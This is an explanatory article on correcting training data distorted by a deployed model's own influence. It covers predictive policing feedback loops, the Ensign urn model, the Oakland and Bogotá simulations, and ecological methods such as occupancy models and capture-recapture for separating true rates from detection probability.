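# Correcting AI training data shaped by the system's own past deployment

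## How does a deployed model shape the data it later learns from?

Organisations that run machine-learning models usually refit them from time to time on newer data. This practice assumes that the model has not influenced those data. The assumption is nearly true for a weather model, because forecasts do not affect the weather. It is false for a model that decides which loan applications to approve, because only approved applicants can repay or default. Each new batch of repayment records therefore covers only people whom the old model rated well.

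Data collected while a system is deployed combine the true signal (the quantity the system should learn, such as the real incident rate in an area) with the effects of the system's own actions. Statisticians, ecologists, economists and computer scientists have all studied when an analyst can recover the true signal from such data.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) describes a housing inspection model built with the city of San Jose, California. The city could not inspect every apartment every year, and it already inspected properties more often and more thoroughly if it considered them riskier. The model scored 4,593 properties by the chance that an inspection would find a serious violation, and a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its accuracy.

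Lamba and colleagues report no retraining on the results, but the city could send inspectors to high-scoring addresses, add their findings to the file and refit the model. A low-scoring address would get no visit, so no violation would be recorded there even if its wiring were faulty. If the city coded the lack of a recorded violation as a zero, that address would be labeled safe in the new training data. If the city left unvisited addresses out, the new model would learn only from places that the old one had rated as risky.

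How much a deployed model shapes the data it later learns from depends on how much the model decides. *Firebird* (2016) reports 19,397 properties in Atlanta as new candidates for fire inspection, against 2,573 inspections a year. At that pace, inspecting them all would take over seven years, so a ranking by risk determines for years which properties get inspected. Chicago's restaurant model had less influence. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), its purpose was to reorder routine inspections, not to change how often inspectors visited any restaurant.

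### Three routes of influence

A deployed model can affect its later training data through selection, through outcomes or through labels:

- Selection: the model decides which cases anyone examines. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.
- Outcomes: the prediction changes what happens. A bank charges a risky-looking borrower more interest, and the extra cost pushes the borrower into default.
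- Labels: the model's output goes into the record as the label or the content. A machine-written photo caption appears on a website, and the next training set includes it as if a person had written it.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give hiring, lending and policing as examples of selection in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Predictive policing software, for example, registers crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. The effect disappears if every case enters the data regardless of the decision. Selection can also happen without anyone deciding to exclude a case. When a voice assistant serves non-native speakers badly, some of them stop using it, so their speech is missing from the recordings that would have improved it.

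For some selected-out cases, the missing outcome can still be found. An inspector could visit a skipped address tomorrow and find a blocked fire exit. But a loan that the bank never made has no repayment history, and *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes such a counterfactual as unobservable in principle. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which an earlier decision determined whose outcomes are known.

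With outcome effects, the records may be complete and accurate but still misleading. Each default at the higher interest rate really occurred, but it does not show what the same borrower would have done at the lower rate. A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. A forecast of likely death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. A forecast of likely readmission can trigger follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the correct warning appears in the data as a false alarm. Researchers call such changes performative effects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, represent them with a distribution map, a function that maps each model that could be deployed to the data its deployment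 would produce.

A deployed model's outputs can become labels in later training data. This has become more common as developers collect training data from the internet, where model outputs "begin to replace human annotations", according to *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). In that study, retraining a deployed model could both make it more useful and amplify its biases.

One score can affect the data in three ways at once. A high score in a housing system might send an inspector to a building, prompt the landlord to make repairs beforehand, and pre-fill a "suspected violation" box that a hurried inspector leaves unchanged. These effects need different remedies. Visiting some addresses at random deals with the score's influence on which buildings are inspected, but not with the landlord's repairs or the pre-filled box. Data also change for reasons unconnected with any model. For example, an ageing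 population alters a hospital's patient records whether or not the hospital uses predictive software.

### Notation

Five symbols cover most of what follows.

- X: the features, or what the system knows about a case in advance, such as a building's past citations.
- Y: the true outcome, such as whether the building has a serious violation.
- e: observation effort, meaning how much looking, testing or checking the case received.
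- R: the recorded outcome, which is what ends up in the file.
- Ŷ: the prediction of the deployed model.

Detection probability is the chance that something present gets into the record, given the effort spent. If the record contains no false alarms, then

recorded rate = true rate × detection probability,

or, in symbols, P(R = 1 | X, e) = P(Y = 1 | X) × p(X, e), where p(X, e) is the detection probability. The second version also needs effort to depend on the features alone. If inspectors act on a tip-off that is not in the file, the places they search hardest will have more violations than their features suggest.

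Effort includes who looks as well as how long they look. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) recounts that Chicago's restaurant model used the group of inspectors making the visit as one of its predictors, so two similar kitchens could get different risk scores because different people inspected them. The model was predicting R, which depended partly on the inspector. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that a system trained on such records may send more resources to the areas with the strictest inspectors.

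The three routes affect the equation in different ways. Selection changes e, the probability of detection, which is zero for an address that nobody visits. Outcome effects change Y itself. When the prediction Ŷ is copied into the record R, the equation no longer holds, because R can then contain violations that no one found.

### Why more data may not help

If a district's file shows 20 incidents a year, inspectors could have found half of 40 incidents or a fifth of 100.

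Under the standard model, a longer record would not distinguish between them. The model assumes that incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, and that each incident enters the record independently with probability p. The recorded count then also follows a Poisson distribution, with average λp. For example, a district with λ = 40 and p = 0.5 and a district with λ = 100 and p = 0.2 both average 20 recorded incidents a year, with the same spread and the same probability of any given count.

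A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to fitting models in biology, gives the formal condition that different values of the parameter must lead to different distributions of the observations. Here only the product λp is identifiable, not λ and p separately.

More data do reduce sampling error. With a true average of 20, a single year's count typically misses by about 4.5, and the mean of 100 such years misses by about 0.45. After a century, the analyst knows λp very precisely but is no closer to knowing whether λ is 40 or 100. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction between sampling error and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who asked in 1949 what would remain uncertain even with exact knowledge of the distribution that generates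 the observations. Manski writes that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can resolve an identification problem.

Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, studied 11,369 annual records from 1,973 US institutions. The number of reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while student numbers barely changed. Either more assaults took place, which would be bad news, or more students came forward, which would be good news. Bradshaw and Blei used national crime survey figures to estimate incidence and reporting separately. They avoided vague starting assumptions, citing an earlier result in which these lead to an infinite expected number of incidents. The accuracy of their estimates therefore depends on how well the national figures match campus life.

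When residents of a New York City neighbourhood report few fallen trees, there may be few fallen trees or few people who report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved that these two cases are indistinguishable without duplicate reports, which analysts often discard. The first report establishes that a tree is down, and the rate of later reports about the same tree shows how readily people there report. They found that incidents in downtown Manhattan were reported at three times the rate of those in Queens, even after adjusting for the type of incident.

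Sometimes the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range, which is called partial identification. If the district's managers can justify assuming that inspectors find between a fifth and a half of all incidents, then 20 recorded incidents a year imply a true rate of 40 to 100. That range may be enough to decide whether to hire another inspector.

### Propensity, overlap and samples the model did not touch

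A case's propensity is the probability that the deployed system showed, checked or accepted it. If San Jose inspected the 500 highest-scoring properties and no others, those 500 would have a propensity of 1 and the other 4,093 a propensity of 0. Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment, prediction or check that an analyst wants to compare. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that overlap is required because the data contain no information about a decision's effect where that decision had no chance of occurring. A strict cutoff at 500 leaves no overlap, so any figure for the remaining properties is an extrapolation.

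Adding some random inspections changes this. Suppose the city also inspects a random 5% of the remaining properties, about 205, and finds serious violations at 30. Each of those 30 represents 20 properties, so the city can estimate that 600 of the remaining properties have serious violations. Analysts call this inverse propensity weighting. It requires the city to know each property's propensity, meaning its chance of being inspected. That is easy to know when a random number generator picks the properties, but hard when a supervisor picks them by instinct.

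The figure of 600 estimates what inspectors would have found if they had visited every property. If they miss half of what is there, the true number is nearer 1,200. Random selection removes the model's influence on which properties are inspected, but it doesn't correct for what inspectors miss.

A sample is model-independent only if the deployed model did not influence the selection, the outcomes or the labels, so random selection is not enough. Randomly chosen addresses do not qualify if landlords had already seen their scores, or if inspectors had the prediction on screen as they filled in the form. Epidemiology shows why such samples are useful. Mielke and Christiansen (2023), in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, proved that in a standard family of epidemic models, the share of infections that goes unreported cannot be determined from the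 epidemic's curve, even though the curve is nonlinear and even when that share is constant. Finding the true number of infections requires a separate source, such as antibody tests on blood donors or a large random sample of the population.

### Why held-out tests miss the problem

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, which are records set aside before training. This check catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not a distortion present in both the training and held-out records.

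Suppose two districts each have 40 real violations per year. Inspectors visit the first district often and find half of its violations, but they find only a tenth of those in the second, so the records show 20 violations in the first and 4 in the second. On held-out records, a model that rates the first district as five times worse will score much better than one that correctly rates the two as equal. Lamba and colleagues tested on a later year to guard against changes over time, but this does not solve the problem if inspectors followed the same pattern that year.

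The test doesn't detect outcome and label effects either. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicted death, and the patient dies, the prediction counts as correct. If an older model supplied the labels, the score measures agreement with that model.

The test can also lead developers to tune a model in the wrong direction. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem in short-range rain forecasting, where the people who assembled the data, not a deployed model, had over-represented rain. A model tested on data with too much rain appears to predict too little. The test also favours whichever of two models predicts more rain, so repeated tuning drifts towards more rain. Weighting the test cases using their selection probabilities restores the values that would hold in use, provided someone recorded those probabilities.

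Even a model that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate without anyone noticing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers a company that uses offline test scores to decide which changes to its AI product to release immediately, which to drop and which to test first in a randomised experiment on users. Once the company adopts this rule, it measures the real effects of only the changes in the last group. If high-scoring changes to a customer support system stop resolving customers' problems, the remaining experiments "can look exactly as before". Schultzberg proposes also running experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the company would otherwise release immediately.

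## Why does retraining on discovered cases send searchers back to the same places?

Researchers have studied predictive policing more closely than most other systems that decide where people look. Forecasting software picks areas for the next shift, officers patrol them, and whatever they find goes into the data for later forecasts. Police files mix these discovered incidents, such as drugs found in a street search, with reported incidents, such as burglaries. Officers can discover incidents only where they patrol, but residents can report them from anywhere.

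### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represented this cycle with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for an incident on record in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
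2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds an incident, add another ball of the same colour. The chance of a find equals the district's true crime rate.

The aim is to patrol in proportion to crime, so that a district with two-thirds of the crime gets two-thirds of the patrols. The third step assumes that officers find crime at the same rate as it occurs. Ensign and colleagues wanted to show that the loop arises even under this assumption, which is favorable to the police.

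Suppose the two districts' true rates are equal. If 60% of the balls are red, 60% of patrols go to A, and on average 60% of the new balls are red. Nothing pushes the share towards the correct 50%. The share shifts by chance early on, then settles because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The final share of red is a draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share of red is usually within a few percentage points of 60%.

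If the true rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Let x be A's share of the balls, and λ_A and λ_B the true rates. Among new balls, the expected fraction that are red is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

When λ_B is the larger rate, this fraction is below x for any mix of balls, so new finds keep lowering A's share towards zero. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% for A and 11% for B. B should get just over half of the patrols, but in the limit it gets all of them.

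A larger gap makes the process easier to follow. Suppose that officers find an incident on 30% of visits to A and 60% of visits to B, and that each district starts with 50 incidents on record. The police make 100 patrols a round and divide them according to the record so far. These are the average results, rounded:

| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Found in A | Found in B | B's share of the record afterwards |
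|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 55% |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 13 | 33 | 59% |
| 3 | 41 | 59 | 12 | 35 | 62% |
| 4 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 37 | 65% |
| 5 | 35 | 65 | 11 | 39 | 67% |
| 6 | 33 | 67 | 10 | 40 | 68% |

B has two-thirds of the crime, so after five rounds the record is almost exactly right, and an audit at that point would find nothing wrong. But B's share keeps rising, to about 80% after 20 rounds and over 90% after 100. This happens because the record adds up finds regardless of how many visits produced them. Dividing finds by visits would give 30% and 60% in every round.

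The theorem describes the long run, which can take a very large number of finds to reach. On average, each colour's percentage growth is proportional to its district's rate. With rates of 10% and 11% and ten balls of each colour at the start, B's average path would reach a 90% share only after about 350 billion finds. Over any realistic period, districts with such similar rates would behave as if their rates were equal, and the early record would largely determine the split. The split can change faster if the software drops old incidents, because each new find then counts for more.

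### The Oakland simulations

Lum and Isaac (2016) had already simulated the loop in *To predict and serve?* using PredPol, one of the largest American crime-forecasting products, whose developers had published its method. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Each square on a city grid has a background crime rate, and every recorded incident temporarily raises that square's predicted rate.

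To measure crime without police data, Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were mostly non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as other areas.

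They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in the records, so this result involves no feedback.

Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by increasing observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and adding the extra crimes to the data for later days. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted squares and other areas kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not its strength in a real city.

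Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac replied that the loop does not depend on their map of drug use. If patrols find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even representative crime data becomes unrepresentative. That is correct, but it does not show how much extra crime patrols find. The news outlet The Markup (2021) noted that the study used no actual PredPol forecasts, and that independent reviews were rare because the companies had not released their raw data.

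Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the Oakland figures. The district with the most drug incidents on record had 609, and a randomly chosen one had 7. The districts' estimated true rates were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so a proportionate split would send 61% of patrols to the first district. The simulation covered 1,000 days, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 runs, the model converged on sending all patrols to the first district.

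Newer simulations work similarly. In *FairSense* (2025), incidents near predicted hotspots are more likely to be discovered. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, found that patrols were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. These simulations test what happens if a feedback loop exists, but they cannot establish that real patrols create one.

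### Discarding some of the finds

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require access to the software's internals. If police go to one district on 90% of days and the other on 10%, they discard 90% of the incidents they discover in the first district and 10% of those in the second from the training data. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new ball only if the two draws differ in colour.

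A given day now adds a red ball if the officer goes to A, finds an incident, and the second ball is black, which has probability x × λ_A × (1 − x). The probability of adding a black ball is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain x(1 − x), which cancels, so red and black balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current mix.

In the worked example, when B gets 80 of 100 patrols, officers find 6 incidents in A and 48 in B, a ratio of one to eight. Keeping 80% of the incidents from A and 20% of those from B leaves 4.8 and 9.6 on average, which matches the true ratio of one to two.

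With this method, the police discard almost three-quarters of that round's finds. Inverse propensity weighting would correct the ratio without discarding any, but neither method helps with a district that gets no patrols.

When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs in this way, its forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the correct split between Oakland districts. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly across 300 simulated one-year runs and did not converge on that split.

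Neither random inspections nor the correction makes up for what officers miss on a visit, so the corrected record converges on each district's true rate multiplied by its detection probability.

Reported incidents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes, but they do not remove it. If discovered and reported incidents have equal weight in the worked example, and both follow the true rates, B's long-run share is 73% under the formula of Ensign and colleagues. That is much better than 100%, but still above the correct 67%.

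For such mixed records, Ensign and colleagues discard only discovered incidents. They also count reports from the unvisited district at full weight, to make up for the incidents that no patrol was there to discover. This works if the public reports crime in proportion to its true rate in each district and if patrols do not affect reporting. They call the link between recorded and true rates one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge that their solutions might fail without it.

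### Why victim reports do not solve the problem

PredPol and the makers of HunchLab, another forecasting product, have answered critics by pointing out that they do not train on arrests. HunchLab's makers said their crime data came from victims' reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether such data would be safe. They used a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

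A reporting rate is a detection probability, and differences in it can reverse how two districts rank in police data. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims in the half-year, but only 13% of those victims went to the police. In Kennedy, 13% of residents had been victims, and 28% of them reported it. Victims who reported were therefore 2.3% of residents in Usaquén and 3.6% in Kennedy, so police files would make Kennedy look worse even though Usaquén had more victims per resident.

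Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime with these rates and trained a PredPol-like model on about four years of it. Each day the model chose 50 hotspots from a grid of one-kilometre squares. A version trained on all crime, reported or not, chose about the right number of hotspots in each district. The version trained only on reported crime chose 20% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to become a hotspot. A simple moving average of past crime counts made similar errors, so the problem was not specific to the PredPol-like model.

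Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, the obvious repair, brought the number of hotspots per district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. The division raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, wherever the unreported crimes took place. A full repair would need accurate reporting rates for hundreds of small areas, and the surveys usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crimes took place.

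Patrols in this simulation affect neither crime nor reporting, so the distortion lasts but does not grow. In practice, though, policing can affect reporting. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If policing changes who calls the police, reported incidents are also part of the feedback loop.

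### Evidence from the field

Mohler, Short and colleagues tested aftershock forecasting with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later examined the arrests from the Los Angeles trial (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). Akpinar and colleagues describe these researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

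The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received a map made by the algorithm or one made by a police analyst, and officers did not know which they had. The map marked 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division did not differ significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests were nearly twice as high or more on algorithm days:

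| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also contained more recorded crime, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that arrests were higher because the algorithm had found places with more crime. That is plausible for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report. But the researchers divided arrests by recorded crimes of every type, so any offences that officers discovered on patrol would increase both numbers.

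The trial tested whether switching maps for a day changed who got arrested. A runaway loop would appear as a gradual drift over months or years, which randomising by day is poorly suited to detecting. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions, so an incident recorded on an algorithm day could influence an analyst's map the following week, and drift in the shared record would affect both sides of the comparison. The trial also lasted only five and a half to eight months in each division. The forecasts did not use arrests as input, so the trial did not test the loop that Ensign and colleagues describe. It also could not show whether the analysts' maps were fair to begin with. Brantingham and colleagues state that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are systematically biased, and that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts target discretionary crimes or arrests.

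Other trials mainly measured whether crime fell. In Shreveport, Louisiana, some districts received maps of predicted property crime in 2012, while others sent extra patrols to recent hotspots, according to RAND, which evaluated the trial. Akpinar and colleagues report that the trial found no statistical evidence that crime fell at the predicted locations. In a Pittsburgh trial, serious violent crime was reportedly 34% lower in temporary hotspots, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. So few arrests could hardly create a feedback loop through arrest records, though patrols might still change what residents report.

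*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) gives more direct evidence on how patrols change the data. Jabri studied a US jurisdiction of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which changed the boxes officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without patrol instructions. She had no data on where officers actually went.

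Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30% in boxes that officers were told to patrol. This deterrence would lower later forecasts for those places and send patrols elsewhere, the opposite of a runaway loop. But calls about gunfire rose by about 0.5 per thousand boxes, roughly equal to the average number of such calls. Officers who hear shots can log them, and residents may be more willing to call when police are near. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents also rose was weaker.

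Gunfire calls were among the inputs to the forecasts, so patrols could raise one input while lowering others. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software uses. Her data cover less than a year around the change and do not show how the effects would accumulate over repeated retraining.

Almost sixty US cities were using PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, describes the results of place-based forecasting as mixed. Predictive policing also continues in forms that target people instead of places. In September 2026, an article in Techdirt's *predictive policing* series, citing the news site 404 Media, described US Border Patrol units that analyse financial records and tell local police which drivers may be worth stopping. If the results of those searches were added to the units'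 data, certain kinds of driver could play the role that districts play in the urn model.

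## How do ecologists separate what is there from how hard they looked?

Correcting for where patrols go does not recover the incidents that officers miss once they arrive. Ecologists face the same problem when they count animals, because most animals hide, sleep or keep quiet some of the time. Their main remedy is to survey the same place more than once and compare the results.

### The occupancy model

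MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, proposed a model that is now a standard tool for wildlife surveys. Observers visit a set of sites several times within a season. At each visit they write down 1 if they detect the species and 0 if they do not, so five visits to one site might give the history 01010. The model has two unknowns:

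- ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the probability that the species is present at a site. This is the true rate.
- p is the probability that a single visit detects the species if it is present. This is the detection probability for one visit.

At the site with history 01010, the species must be present, because the model allows no false detections. The observers missed it, found it, missed it, found it and missed it again. If the visits are independent, the probability of this history is

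ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) = ψp²(1 − p)³.

The history 00000 has two possible explanations. Either the species was there and the observers missed it five times, or it was not there at all. The probability of the history is the sum of the two:

ψ(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − ψ).

An analyst who codes every blank site as empty ignores the first term. After five visits with ψ = 0.6, this does little harm if p = 0.5, since only about one blank site in 22 has the species. If p = 0.1, almost half of the blank sites have it.

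Multiplying the probabilities of all the sites' histories gives the likelihood of the whole dataset, and software finds the values of ψ and p that make it largest. A visit that did not take place contributes no factor to the product, so sites can have different numbers of visits.

### A worked example

Suppose a species lives at 60 of 100 sites, and observers have a 50% chance of detecting it each time they visit one of those 60. They visit every site twice. On average, they find the species on both visits at 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 sites, on only one visit at 30 sites, and on neither visit at the other 15. Including the 40 empty sites, they never see it at 55 sites.

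The observers know only that 15 sites had two sightings, 30 had one and 55 had none. The naive estimate is the share of sites with any sighting, which is 45%.

On the first visit, surveyors detected the species at 30 sites, made up of the 15 where they saw it twice and half of the 30 where they saw it once. Because the species is present at those 30 sites, the share where they detected it again on the second visit estimates the detection probability, p = 15/30 = 0.5. They found the species at 30% of all sites on the first visit, and that share equals ψp, so the correct figure is ψ = 0.30/0.5 = 0.6.

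Estimating p from every visit to the 45 sites with a sighting would give 60 detections in 90 visits, or 0.67. This is too high because a site is counted only if at least one visit succeeded. *Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I* (Karavarsamis and Huggins, 2018) avoids this bias by estimating p only from visits made after the first detection at each site. In the example, only the 30 sites with a detection on the first visit have such a visit, so p is again 15/30. The paper then divides the naive estimate by the chance of at least one detection in two visits, and 0.45/0.75 is also 0.6.

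The second visit makes ψ and p identifiable. After one visit, an analyst knows only that ψp = 0.30, which fits every row of this table equally well:

| Sites where the species is present | Detection probability per visit | Seen twice | Seen once | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 45 | 0.67 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 9 | 42 | 49 |

After two visits, only the third row matches the data.

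Real counts would differ from these averages by chance. MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, give a formula for the resulting error. If observers visit each of s sites K times, and p* = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ is the chance of at least one detection at an occupied site, then in large samples the variance of the estimate of ψ is

(ψ/s) × [(1 − ψ) + (1 − p*) / (p* − Kp(1 − p)ᴷ⁻¹)].

In the example, the variance is 0.0084, which gives a standard error of about 0.09. A single survey of this size would put ψ between roughly 42% and 78%, a range that includes the naive 45%. If observers never missed the species, the standard error would be about 0.05. Spreading the same 200 or so visits over 67 sites, with three visits to each, would reduce it from 0.09 to about 0.08. MacKenzie and Royle recommend at least three visits per site when p is above 0.5, and more when it is lower.

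Simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues also show that two visits give reasonable estimates only when p is at least 0.5. When detection was poor, the estimate of ψ sometimes went to 1, because it was hard to tell from the data whether a site was empty or observers had missed the species. They advise doubting any estimate of ψ close to 1 when p is below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits.

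They also applied the model to real data. In the spring of 2000, volunteers listened for American toads at 29 wetlands around Washington and Baltimore, for three minutes at a time after sundown. They visited each site about nine times on average. The volunteers heard toads at 10 sites, or 34%, and the model estimated that toads were present at 49%. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the size of the correction is uncertain. For the spring peeper, a small frog, the correction was negligible, from 83% of sites to 85%.

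Ecologists can get repeat observations without returning to a site. Kelleher, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, in *Twenty years of dynamic occupancy models*, list alternatives such as using several observers on one visit or surveying several plots within a site. Observers can also record how long they searched before the first detection. *Time-to-Detection Occupancy Modeling* (2018) describes how one observer can use these times to estimate detection probability from a single visit. For instance, suppose observers first detect a species at 20 sites in the first five minutes, at 10 more in the next five and at 5 more in the five after that. New detections are halving every five minutes, so the total should approach 40. The observers have found the species at 35 sites, so they have probably missed it at about five.

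### Capture-recapture

The same calculation is much older than the occupancy model. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then later make a second catch and count the marked animals in it. If marked animals are as easy to catch as unmarked ones, the marked share of the second catch estimates the share of the population caught the first time.

Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, derive the estimator from the overlap between the two catches. Let n be the unknown population, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of catching an animal on each occasion. If the occasions are independent, the expected number of animals caught both times is np₁p₂. The first catch, N₁, estimates np₁, and the second, N₂, estimates np₂. Multiplying the two catches and dividing by the overlap, N₁₂, therefore leaves n:

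n = N₁N₂ / N₁₂.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. In the worked example, occupied sites take the place of animals. Each visit "caught" 30 sites and 15 sites were caught twice, so the estimate is 30 × 30/15 = 60 occupied sites. The probability of detection can differ between the two visits (p₁ and p₂). An occupancy survey also has an advantage over trapping, because the surveyor knows that 55 sites had no sighting, while a trapper has no record of animals that were never caught.

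Researchers use the same method to count people who appear on incomplete lists, such as drug users, homeless people or victims of armed conflict. If two lists are independent, a larger overlap between them suggests that fewer people are missing from both. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) warns that analysts cannot verify this independence from the data, so the people who design the lists must create conditions in which it is likely to hold. Analysts can also split the population by age, sex or region and assume independence only within each group.

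A third list helps, but analysts still need an assumption, because the general model has eight unknowns and three lists give only seven observable patterns, from "on the first list only" to "on all three". Dulce Rubio and colleagues remove one unknown by assuming that any link between two lists is equally strong among people who are on the third list and people who are not. Their method, unlike the two-list method, allows pairs of lists to depend on each other.

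They used this approach with three lists to estimate deaths in the Gaza Strip from 7 October 2023 to 30 June 2024. They estimated 59,441 deaths (95% confidence interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26% more than the official count. The interval covers only sampling error, so it would be too narrow if the assumption about the lists were wrong.

### Counts, distances and effort

In many surveys, ecologists count animals instead of recording whether a species is present. Royle (2004), in *N-Mixture Models for Estimating Population Size from Spatially Replicated Counts*, adapted the repeated-visit approach to counts. In the model, each site has an unknown number of animals, N, which stays fixed across visits. Observers count each animal with probability p on each visit, and N varies between sites according to a Poisson distribution with mean λ.

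Ecologists estimate p from how closely repeat counts of the same site agree. If observers see nearly every animal, a site with ten animals gives a count near ten each time, but if they miss most of them, counts at one site vary almost as much as counts at different sites. Under Royle's Poisson model, the correlation between two counts of the same site is exactly p. So if repeat counts in many similar districts averaged 20 recorded hazards, a correlation of 0.5 would suggest an average of 40 real hazards, and a correlation of 0.2 would suggest 100.

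Kery, Royle and Schmid (2005), in *Modeling avian abundance from replicated counts using binomial mixture models*, applied the method to Swiss birds. Their estimates were between 1.1 and 8.9 times those from territory maps, with a median of 1.8. They concluded that three surveys were too few to find every territory, although the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap was model error. The animals are unmarked, so the model estimates p, the detection probability, only from the pattern of the counts. Madsen and Royle (2023), in *A review of N-mixture models*, caution that the data may not clearly identify the parameters.

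Distance sampling can estimate detection probability from a single pass. Observers walk straight lines and record each animal's distance from the line. If the lines are placed at random, animals should be about equally common at every distance, so a drop in sightings farther away reflects missed animals. Suppose observers record 40 animals within ten metres of the line, then 30, 20 and 10 in the next three ten-metre bands. If they miss none in the nearest band, each band contains about 40 animals, or 160 in total. They saw 100, so the average detection probability is 100/160, or about 0.63. In practice, analysts fit a smooth curve, the detection function, to the distances.

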